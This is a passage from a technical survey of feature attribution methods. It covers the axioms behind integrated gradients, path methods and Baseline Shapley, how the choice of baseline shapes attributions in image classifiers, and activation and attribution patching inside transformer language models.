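- *Proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values.
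- *Demand monotonicity*: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution.

| | Gradient × input | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero for unused features | yes | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes |
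| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | no, moving the zero point changes it | yes | yes |
| Proportionality | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | no | no | yes |

IG and Baseline Shapley differ only in the last two rows. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate proportionality with (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. IG splits it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, and Baseline Shapley splits it into 170 and 46. If the features are dollars that two people put into the same fund, IG's split seems fairer. The case for proportionality is less clear when the features are pixels in an image.

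IG fails demand monotonicity on the function min(x₁, x₂). With x₂ fixed at 1 and a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ an attribution of 0.9 when x₁ is 0.9, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. When x₁ rises to 1.1, x₂ becomes the smaller input, and x₁'s attribution drops to 0. Under Baseline Shapley, x₁'s attribution rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that ReLUs and maximum operations can make IG hypersensitive to small changes in the input. This cannot happen if there is a limit on how fast the function's gradient changes.

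### Why the usual axioms leave many methods

IG belongs to a large family called path methods. Let γ(t) be any path from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature i is then

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The completeness proof works for every such path. For x₁²x₂, following the curve x₂ = x₁ᵏ gives x₁ an attribution of 2/(k + 2). The straight line has k = 1 and gives 2/3, while k = 2 gives 1/2, and varying k can give x₁ any share between 0 and 1. Baseline Shapley is an average of path methods, one for each order in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values.

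Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero attribution for unused features, relying on a theorem that the economist Eric Friedman published in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman studied cost sharing and assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that no participant pays a negative share. His theorem therefore covers only averages of monotone paths, on which no feature ever moves away from its final value. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, and attributions can be negative, so the four axioms also allow paths that double back.

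Such paths can produce absurd results. For the function x₁x₂, one such path starts at (0, 0), goes once counterclockwise around the unit square, and then follows the bottom and right edges to (1, 1). It gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2, although raising x₁ never lowers the output in the square.

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded these cases by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any feature towards its actual value never lowers the output. With this axiom, Friedman's result holds for smooth networks and, under minor conditions, for ReLU networks. The methods that remain are exactly the averages of attributions along monotone paths, which still include both IG and Baseline Shapley.

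Symmetry does not single out IG among single-path methods either, although Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that it does. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight when two features start at the same value and end at the same value, and curved otherwise. These paths satisfy symmetry because it constrains only the first case. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to use it instead of the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that IG is the only method with a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Baseline Shapley also satisfies both, and is excluded only because it averages over several paths.

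Singling out IG without assuming a path requires a stronger axiom, such as proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that IG is the only method that satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and Najmi had already argued that proportionality leads to IG and demand monotonicity leads to Baseline Shapley, though Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in the earlier paper's reduction of attribution to cost sharing. The choice between IG and Baseline Shapley is therefore largely a choice between proportionality and demand monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

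### Does a change of coordinates pick out the straight line?

The AI safety lab Apollo Research proposed a different extra axiom, meant for the inside of a network, in *Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* (2024). The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, which researchers can describe with any set of axes. Suppose we rotate the axes so that the first one points from the baseline to the actual activation vector. All the other coordinates are then at their baseline values. Under the axiom, the first coordinate must get the entire attribution and the others nothing.

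Apollo's proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem and uses a test function to exclude every path but the straight one. Let u be the coordinate along the activation vector, r the distance from the straight line, and L the length of the vector. Up to a constant, the function is u · exp(−zr²) for some positive number z, so the output changes by L between the baseline and the actual activations. Along the straight line, r is 0 and the slope in u is 1, so the attribution to u is L. On any monotone path that leaves the line, the slope in u is below 1 for part of the way, so the attribution to u is less than L. By completeness, the rest is attributed to the other coordinates.

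The calculation is sound after one repair. The sketch assumes that no path gives a sideways coordinate a negative attribution, so an average over bent paths cannot cancel to zero. In three or more dimensions, a single sideways coordinate can get a negative attribution. However, the sideways attributions still have a positive total on every bent path, which is enough for the argument. The sketch also assumes monotone paths, so it needs non-decreasing positivity as a further axiom.

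A more serious problem is that the proof keeps the same path when the axes change, which the axiom as worded does not require. In the earlier example, x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), we can rotate the axes to u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The coordinate v is zero at both the baseline and the input. If we keep Baseline Shapley's two original paths along the edges of the square and compute attributions in the new coordinates, v gets 1/12, which violates the axiom. But if we run Baseline Shapley again in the new coordinates, changing v from its baseline value to its input value has no effect, so v gets 0 and u gets 1. Baseline Shapley then satisfies the axiom, as does any other monotone path method that we apply again in the new coordinates.

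The argument does establish that the straight line is the only monotone path that works in every rotated coordinate system. This is an advantage in a hidden layer, where the choice of axes may be arbitrary. It does not make IG the only method that satisfies Apollo's five axioms. IG's attributions to individual coordinates also still depend on the axes, and are (2/3, 1/3) in the original ones and (1, 0) in the rotated ones.

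### Is completeness worth having?

One commenter on Apollo's post rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can provide it, for networks or for attribution in general. They also saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, which IG includes in its average. Someone tentatively defended the post, replying that completeness normalises attributions and that numbers with no limit on their size hardly count as attributions. They added that the title calls IG only a "decent" method.

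The objection about the gradient is too broad if it applies to every point away from the input. In the saturated network, the output changes only in the half of the line closer to the baseline, so a method that ignores that half misses all of the change. The objection is stronger inside a network, where the network may never produce an all-zero activation vector, and the slopes near that vector may have little to do with normal operation.

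Normalisation alone is also a weak argument for IG, because we could get it by dividing gradient × input by its total. This turns (2, 1) into (2/3, 1/3), the same as IG in this case. But the divisor depends on the whole function, so the rescaled method isn't linear, and it is undefined in the saturated network, where the total is zero. IG's advantage is that it satisfies both completeness and linearity.

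When features interact, complete attributions can differ from the effects of removing each feature. In the earlier example of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each feature has a removal effect of 1, but a complete, symmetric method must report ½ for each. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where customers may want attributions that add up to the amount charged. A researcher who wants to predict what happens when a component is removed has little use for such a total.

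Apollo gave up completeness in its own application, which measured how strongly features in adjacent layers interact as part of a method called the Local Interaction Basis. On a single input, the most relevant direction is trivially the activation vector itself, so Apollo combined attributions over many inputs. It took their root mean square to stop positive and negative values from cancelling, so the results no longer add up to the output.

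### Building attributions from simple functions

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* abandons most of the axioms in response to the dispute. It argues that completeness and zero attribution for unused features are too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and a continuity condition, which requires functions with nearly the same outputs everywhere to have nearly the same attributions.

In this construction, the user first decides how to attribute functions that equal 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. Any continuous model is close to a weighted sum of these functions, so linearity and continuity then determine the model's attributions. In the paper's two-feature example, a feature gets credit for a box if its value lies within the box's range along that feature. The credit is proportional to the box's width along the other feature. For a full model, the attribution of x₁ is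 then the average output when x₁ keeps its actual value and x₂ varies over its whole range.

If both features range from 0 to 1, this rule gives x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) attributions of 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 5/6, although the output is 1. It also gives credit to unused features. For the function f = x₁, the unused x₂ gets 1/2, because that is the average output. These numbers are meaningful as averages, but they do not measure contributions relative to a baseline. The framework also allows other choices for the boxes, so people can still disagree about these simplest cases instead of about axioms.

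The continuity condition exposes a weakness of IG. For example, the function 0.01 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slope is 10 in x₁ and −10 in x₂ at every point, so IG gives attributions of 10 and −10. Adding this function to a model would barely change the model's outputs but could completely change its attributions. Baseline Shapley uses only outputs, so it would give both features attributions near zero.

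### Changing the path or the weights

The gradients of real networks fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs, and several variants of IG are designed to keep this noise out of the attributions. In Guided IG, the path is built step by step, changing features with small gradients first. Blur-IG is instead meant to avoid the information that an artificial baseline, such as a black image, can introduce. Its path starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it.

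A path that isn't straight can still preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas constructed such paths that preserve it for every function. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) argues that a path adapted to a particular function can preserve it for that function. Its method, Geodesic IG, follows shortest paths in a curved geometry.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object that Guided IG discards useful gradients along with the noise. They keep the straight line but divide each step's change in output among the features differently. Feature i gets a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is its gradient and a larger setting τ makes the shares more equal. They aim to stop imperceptible changes to an image from altering its explanation. Averaged over several image classifiers, the attributions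 were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. On tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, the average lead was 0.44%.

The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the method keeps completeness. It no longer guarantees zero attribution for unused features, because a feature with a gradient of zero still gets a share proportional to exp(0) = 1. Some of the added stability comes from spreading attribution more evenly. A very large τ would give every pixel the same attribution, which would be perfectly stable relative to the output but would not show which pixels affected it.

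## How much do attributions depend on the baseline, and can one be chosen on principle?

The choice of baseline can determine which feature receives the entire attribution. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients (IG) with the baseline (0, 0) attributes 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ stays constant along the path, so its attribution is 0. The slope in x₂ is x₁² = 1 throughout, so x₂ gets 1. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ stays constant and x₁ gets 1.

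| Baseline | Output at the baseline | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair sums to 1, the change in output, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one of them. Most people want a baseline in which the features are missing. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out that missingness has a clear meaning in the game theory behind IG, where a player can stay out of the game. But every pixel in a network's input must have some value, so none can be left out in the same way.

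### What does it mean for a pixel to be missing?

Zero is the most common baseline. In an image it usually means black, and in text it means a vector of zeros in place of a word's vector. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero indicates a fatal level rather than a missing measurement. If a patient had a reading of zero, IG with a zero baseline would attribute none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar, because the reading equals the baseline.

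Black pixels get no credit for the same reason. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied IG with a black baseline to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the black parts of a killer whale did not show up in the attribution map. By completeness, the attributions of the other pixels add up to the whole change in output. The map is correct as a comparison with black, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, but a reader may well conclude that the network ignored the whale's black skin.

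Another of their experiments shows how badly this could mislead someone. They altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. In an image of a 0, the corner is black, so a black baseline must assign it zero attribution, even though the network can identify the digit from it.

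Changing the baseline to another constant colour only moves the blind spot to that colour. The mean baseline uses the average colour, which treats a missing pixel as a typical one. Sarpong and Commey note that the average image in ImageNet, the standard photo dataset for such classifiers, is a uniform grey, so grey objects lose credit instead of black ones. We could avoid blind spots by giving each pixel the allowed value farthest from its actual one. But the result is a harsh negative of the original image and contains far too much information about it to represent missing information.

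A blurred copy of the image seems closer to what people mean by missing information, because blurring removes detail without adding anything new. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours. In an evenly coloured area, such as a clear sky, that average barely differs from the original, so a blurred baseline gives the area little credit and favours edges and texture.

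With a random noise baseline, a missing pixel is one that could have any value. A single noise image will match some of the input's pixels by chance, and those pixels will receive no attribution, so users have to average the attributions over many noise images. The pixels in a noise image are also independent of their neighbours, unlike those in photographs.

Samples from the training data avoid that assumption. Expected gradients, a method introduced by Erion and colleagues, draws a training image x′ and a random point t between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at that point on the line from x′ to x, and multiplies it by the difference between the images. The attribution is the average over many draws:

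EGᵢ = average over x′ and t of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)).

The attributions from expected gradients sum to f(x) minus the average output over the data. A black pixel now gets credit whenever the sampled images are brighter at that position and the difference affects the output. In the altered digits, the method did highlight the corner.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a classifier found a tumour in a microscope slide by using samples from slides without tumours as the baseline. The baseline then represents what the network would have received from a patient without a tumour, rather than a missing input.

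### Two networks with the same behaviour

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) argued in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that many attribution methods are unreliable. They compared a trained network with a second one that receives every image with a constant m added. To cancel the shift, they changed the second network's first-layer biases from b to b − wm, where w is the layer's weights. For any image x, w(x + m) + b − wm equals wx + b, so the two networks have the same activations, outputs and gradients from the first layer on. Gradient × input still gave them different attributions, as did IG with an all-zero baseline.

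We can build the same kind of pair from x₁²x₂. The second network takes u = x₁ − 1 instead of x₁ and computes (u + 1)²x₂. The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the output is still 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2/3, 1/3) for the original network and (0, 1) for the second. The attributions differ because u = 0 means x₁ = 1, so the second network's zero baseline is the baseline (1, 0) from the table above. If we shift the baseline along with the input, to u = −1, IG gives (2/3, 1/3) for both.

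The construction shows that an "all zeros" baseline is ambiguous unless we know how the inputs were prepared. As with the standardised data described earlier, if the software subtracts the average colour from each image, zero stands for that colour rather than black. Two people who both report a zero baseline may therefore have used different baseline images.

The two networks in the input-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues compute different functions. Given the numbers (0, 1), the original outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so IG can give them different attributions without violating implementation invariance. IG passed the test with a black image as the baseline, because the baseline shifted along with the inputs. Gradient × input cannot be fixed this way because it has no explicit baseline to set. The result is a strong argument against implicit baselines but a weak one against baselines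 in general, and it gives no reason to prefer black to grey.

### How much does the choice matter in a trained network?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet18, a fairly small image network. They used three baselines and scored each attribution map by how well it ranked the pixels. To do this, they added pixels in order of attribution and tracked how fast the network's confidence rose. They also removed pixels in the same order and tracked how fast it fell. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

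One study compared IG with Guided IG and its own method, Spectral IG. Spectral IG breaks the difference between the image and the baseline into components and adds the largest first, so the overall structure appears before the fine detail.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

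Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred image nearly doubles IG's score and moves it above Guided IG in the ranking. Spectral IG scores best with both of these baselines, but Guided IG scores best when the baseline is the mean.

Kim and colleagues take Spectral IG's small range as evidence that it is robust, which is fair for these three baselines. However, Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a zero baseline, which their main experiments use, but by only 0.010 with a blurred baseline. On this network, keeping the straight line and changing the baseline therefore gives most of what looks like the benefit of a better path. A comparison of attribution methods that uses only a black baseline can mislead as a result.

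An earlier comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues also found no baseline that was clearly best. They used several baselines to rank the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, then replaced the top pixels with either the average colour or a blurred version. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise beat most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test used blurring, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that resemble their replacement values. When they instead replaced a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

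These experiments measure how well a map ranks pixels for one kind of test. They don't establish which baseline is right, so a principled choice needs some other argument. Sturmfels and colleagues said they had reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

### Should the output at the baseline be neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero, which takes one run of the network. If it is, the attributions account for nearly the whole score of the input, which suits someone who wants to explain the entire prediction.

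However, requiring a near-zero output still leaves many possible baselines. All three baselines in the first table have an output of exactly zero, but x₁ receives anywhere from none to all of the credit depending on which one we use. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns a probability near zero to "killer whale" for almost any photograph of something else, so a photograph of a teapot would qualify as a baseline. If we attribute a logit instead of a probability, zero isn't neutral, since only differences between logits affect the prediction.

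Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject outright the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero. They studied DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs a class and box coordinates for each. DETR outputs boxes and class scores even for a completely black image. No known image sets all of these to zero at once, and finding an input that produces a desired output is very hard. Cui and Fan suspect that the rule only seemed to work because Sundararajan and colleagues mainly applied it to classifiers, where softmax pushes most probabilities close to zero.

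A near-zero score is worth reporting because it shows how much of the output the attributions cover, but it cannot be used to choose the baseline.

### Staying near the data

The earlier objection to gradients near an all-zero activation vector also applies to inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that a straight path from an all-zero input may begin far from the training data, where training never corrected the network's behaviour. A baseline near the data is meant to avoid this. It also changes the question slightly, to what distinguishes this input from a realistic alternative.

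Even with a realistic baseline, the path can pass through unrealistic images. The midpoint between a photograph of a whale and one of a goldfinch overlays the two, and the network was probably not trained on images like that. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge this problem for both IG and expected gradients. Some methods try to keep the whole path near the data by using a second network that generates realistic images, but errors in that network can then affect the explanation.

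Requiring the baseline to be near the data still leaves many realistic inputs to choose from. Expected gradients averages the attributions over all of them, so the result describes what distinguishes this input from the data in general. Suppose the data for x₁²x₂ consists of the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), equally often. The first three give the attributions in the table at the start of the section, and the last gives (0, 0) because it is the input itself. The average is (5/12, 1/3). These attributions sum to 3/4, which is the output for this input, 1, minus the average output over the data, 1/4.

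Now suppose the two features always have the same value in the data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The average becomes (1/3, 1/6). The network and the input haven't changed, but x₁ now gets twice as much credit as x₂, up from 1.25 times, because the average no longer includes the comparisons with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Expected gradients replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a population, which is often easier to defend. The attributions then change with the population, which is a drawback for some purposes and not for others. A bank customer who wants to know why their score differs from other customers' scores needs an answer that depends on those customers, but an engineer who wants to know what a fixed network computes may not want the answer to change when someone collects a new dataset.

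Averaging the baselines before running IG gives a different result from expected gradients. The average of the four points is (½, ½), and IG from there gives (7/12, 7/24). These sum to 7/8 because the output at the average input is 1/8, not the average output of 1/4. A mean baseline compares the input with a single point that may never occur, whereas expected gradients compares it with each data point.

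The average also takes longer to compute accurately, because the samples have to cover both the path and the data. With the same 500 gradient samples, Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients satisfied completeness less closely than IG. They left users to decide whether removing the blind spot for one colour justifies the larger error. Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. If a feature's attribution is +1 for half the baselines and −1 for the other half, the average is zero, even though the feature mattered in every comparison.

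### Nearby inputs and opposite classes

A baseline can also be local, so that the attributions describe small changes to a particular input. Among other baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues tried Gaussian noise centred on the image, averaging the attributions over many draws. In a linear model, this average is zero for every feature, however large its weight, because the baseline is above the feature's actual value as often as it is below.

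In a nonlinear model, the attributions that remain are due to curvature. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), noise with variance σ² gives attributions of −σ² to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The attribution to x₁ is negative because x₁² curves upwards, so random changes in x₁ raise the average output above 1. These attributions measure how noise affects the output, which few people who ask for an attribution want to know. SmoothGrad, a related method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, avoids the cancellation. When its users multiply by the input, they multiply each gradient by the whole noisy image rather than by the noise alone, which brings back an implicit baseline of zero.

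Another local approach uses an adversarial example as the baseline, an image changed just enough to make the network give a different answer. The attribution then reflects the difference between the prediction and a nearby mistake. The changes can be invisible to people, so the credited pixels need not correspond to anything recognisable. In the comparisons by Kim and colleagues, one such method, Adversarial Gradient Integration, scored 0.164 on ImageNet with ResNet18, about the same as IG's 0.159. On photographs of flowers, it scored 0.014, compared with 0.177 for IG. The method also uses a different path from IG, so the baseline may not have caused this difference.

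An opposite-class baseline sacrifices closeness for a comparison that people can understand. A pathologist who asks why the network found a tumour probably wants to know how the slide differs from healthy tissue. Vu and colleagues cut each slide into patches, used another network to turn each patch into a feature vector, and explained the classifier that combines the patches. They argue that the usual baselines work poorly here because a vector of zeros may carry an unintended meaning, the dataset mean leans towards the most common class, and random samples may come from the same class as the slide. So they drew baseline patches from 30 slides of the opposite class.

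Their experiments don't show how much the opposite-class baseline helped, because every path method they tested used it. The nearest thing to a control is the plain gradient, which needs no baseline. In one of their tests, on slides with breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the plain gradient scored 0.893, IG 0.891 and random maps 0.356. For one type of kidney cancer, IG scored 0.093, hardly better than the random maps at 0.092. With this test and classifier, the opposite-class baseline gave IG no visible advantage over the plain gradient.

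Their own method did better, with scores of 0.950 and 0.204 in the same two settings. But it explains a different quantity: its attributions sum to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the baseline's, so they account for how far the prediction moved but not which class it moved towards.

The main drawback of an opposite-class baseline is that someone has to decide what the opposite is. This is easy for tumour and no tumour, but each of three kinds of kidney cancer has two possible opposites. The two sets of slides may also differ in ways unrelated to disease, such as staining, and if the network responds to staining, the attributions will include it. This could help an auditor discover that the network responds to staining. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) mentions a similar idea in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions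 than a zero baseline. Physicists already define a signal by how it differs from the background, so their choice of baseline follows from the question they are asking.

### Choosing the baseline by the network's uncertainty

Martino and Tschiatschek also propose a baseline with a neutral output, but they define neutral more strictly. They look for an input for which the network assigns the same probability to every class, which is the prediction with the highest possible entropy, or uncertainty. The attributions then show which pixels moved the network from that uniform prediction to its actual one.

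FRInGe starts from the prediction for the actual image and plans a route to the uniform prediction. It measures the length of this route by the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard distance between probability distributions:

d(p, q) = 2 · arccos(Σ √(p꜀ · q꜀)), summed over the classes c.

Taking the square root of each probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere, where the shortest path between two distributions is an arc. For two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), compared with an ordinary average of (0.7, 0.3). FRInGe then changes the image in small steps so that the network's prediction follows the arc, and adds up the gradients of the target logit along the way. The last image becomes the baseline.

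This removes the need to guess which input the network would treat as uninformative, but some arbitrary choices remain because many images can produce the same uniform prediction. The image FRInGe reaches depends on limits on the step size and on settings that favour smooth images. When Martino and Tschiatschek ran a simpler version without those settings on one photograph, the network's uncertainty changed substantially while the image still looked much like the original, so an image can be uninformative to the network but still recognisable to a person.

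The method can also stop before it reaches its target, a uniform prediction. Even without one of the limits on step size, the KL divergence between the final prediction and this target averaged 2.4 on ResNet-50, but only 0.15 on ResNet-18. A completely certain prediction over 1,000 classes would have a divergence of 6.9. With the limit in place, the attributions came within about 1% of completeness on ResNet-18, but were off by 42% of the change in output on ResNet-50.

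Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe against ten other methods on six image networks. It had the best average score on five of the networks in an insertion test that checks whether the size of the attributions matches the changes in the network's confidence. Blur-IG did better on ordinary insertion and deletion tests, which they think may be because those tests also blur the pixels. FRInGe changes both the baseline and the path, so neither result isolates the effect of the baseline.

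It is also slow, taking between 44 and 319 seconds per image on an H100 GPU, which is 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps. A faster version treats the prediction as a choice between the target class and all other classes. That may be enough for most users, who want to know why the network chose one class, not how it ranked the others.

### The case for always using zero

Cui and Fan, by contrast, recommend a completely black baseline for explaining an image on its own. They argue that both people and networks understand an image through its pixel values, which are measured from zero. In their view, the user should choose the baseline input first and accept whatever output the network produces for it.

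A fixed rule takes no extra work to apply, works for networks with several outputs, and makes results from different papers easier to compare. Cui and Fan recommend such a rule, but they allow any other image as the baseline if the user wants to compare two images.

Their argument for zero in particular is weak. They compare the baseline to the stationary ground, from which we measure a car's speed. The ground is a useful convention for cars, but a passenger walking through a train may prefer to measure from the carriage. The position of zero on a pixel scale is also a convention, and Kindermans and colleagues exploited this. The rule also keeps the blind spot for black pixels, and Kim and colleagues found zero to be the worst of the three baselines for IG. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and suggest a blurred or average image instead.

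Cui and Fan judge an explanation by its attribution error, which amounts to the completeness check described earlier. With enough steps, IG can pass that check from almost any baseline, so a small error is not evidence that the baseline was a good choice.

### Is baseline dependence a defect?

Some researchers treat the dependence as a flaw to remove. Martino and Tschiatschek list it among the weaknesses of IG, along with numerical error and noisy gradients. Sarpong and Commey disagree, arguing that changing the baseline changes the question, so a correct method should give a different answer. They consider the dependence a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

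The second view is right about comparisons that someone wants to make. A rejected loan applicant could ask how they differ from the average applicant or from accepted applicants who barely qualified. Income may explain the first difference and existing debt the second. An attribution method that gave the same result for both comparisons would be of little use.

But stating the baseline isn't always enough. Someone might ask what the network used, compared with having no information. A black, grey or blurred image could plausibly stand in for missing information, and the results of Kim and colleagues show that these baselines are far from interchangeable. If the leading features change with the baseline, the question doesn't determine the answer. Writing "black baseline" in the methods section then lets others reproduce the result, but doesn't justify it.

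So a baseline can be chosen on principle when the question specifies what to compare the input with, such as healthy tissue, background events or accepted applicants. When the question refers only to absence, none of the proposals above determines a single baseline. Too many baselines give a neutral output, methods that use data or averaging require choosing a population, and a fixed zero is a convention. In that case, it is reasonable to try several baselines that fit the question and rely only on the conclusions they share, or to ask a more specific question.

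### What should a paper report about its baseline?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. The items cover the network and the output to be explained, the choice of features, the baseline, how the method represents absent features, the path, the axioms, the numerical accuracy, the results of sanity checks and other tests, and the known weaknesses that apply. They ask papers to state the exact baseline or, if a set of baselines was used, where the samples came from and how many there were.

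This takes little space. One of their examples describes IG applied to a logit of a ResNet-50 classifier, with a baseline blurred by a Gaussian filter 30 pixels wide, a straight path of 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The blur width needs to be stated because it varies between papers. Sturmfels and colleagues used a setting of 20, and Kim and colleagues ran Blur-IG with a maximum of 35.

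The evidence in this section supports three additions to the checklist. A paper should specify whether the baseline values apply before or after preprocessing, since otherwise "zero" could mean black or average grey. It should report the outputs at both the baseline and the input, because the attributions explain only the difference between them. It should also explain why the baseline suits the question and include results for at least one other equally suitable baseline.

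## How are outputs attributed to components inside a language model?

Inside a language model, the baseline is often another prompt. Researchers record each component's activation on the actual prompt and on a reference prompt, then calculate how much the output would change if one component had its reference activation instead. The model produces these reference activations on a real input, which avoids some of the problems with using a black or grey image as the baseline. The drawback is that a component gets credit only for responding to the difference between the two prompts.

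### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the prompt. Together these vectors form the residual stream, the running total mentioned earlier. If r is the stream, a the output of a layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP, then layer l computes

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the current token's query. It then adds up the values using the softmax weights described earlier. An MLP handles each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits for the next token.

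### Activation patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the method with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". The metric M is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Activation patching then takes four steps:

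1. Run the model on one prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved value and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record the change in M.
4. Repeat for every other component.

In GPT-2 Small, Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. In early layers, only patching the token with the changed name affected the output. The effect moved to the final token around layers 7 and 8, where the model passes on the information about the repeated name. Components that recognise English or predict that a name comes next get no attribution, because they do the same thing on both prompts. A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution for the same reason, but here the researcher intends the omission.

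The method needs one run per component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Testing each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 2.7 billion runs.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. If we hold the prompt fixed, M is a function of a single component's activation a. Patching in the reference activation a_ref changes the metric by M(a_ref) − M(a), and the linear approximation at a gives

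M(a_ref) − M(a) ≈ (a_ref − a) · ∇M(a).

Suppose a component's activation is (2, 1), the reference activation is (0, 3) and the gradient of the metric is (0.5, −0.25). Patching in the reference changes the activation by (−2, 2), so the estimated change in the metric is −2 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = −1.5. The component's attribution, with the reference activation as the baseline, is the negative of this change, 1.5.

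One forward pass on the reference prompt gives a_ref for every component, and one on the actual prompt gives every a. A single backward pass from M then gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes the derivative with respect to each activation on its way to the input. Each derivative includes the component's effects through all later layers. Each component then needs only one subtraction and one multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, patching takes 30,000 times as much compute.

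Attributions from the same layer can be added together, so the attribution of all the heads in layer 7 is the sum of their individual attributions. Adding the attribution of a head in layer 8 could count the same effect twice, because that head may just be passing on what a head in layer 7 wrote.

Nanda compared attribution patching's estimates with full patching in GPT-2 Small. The estimates were good for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Layer normalisation rescales the stream, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the whole stream. Changing one head's output is a relatively small change, while replacing the entire stream is a large one. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to find candidates and then testing them with stricter methods.

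### How attribution patching misses important components

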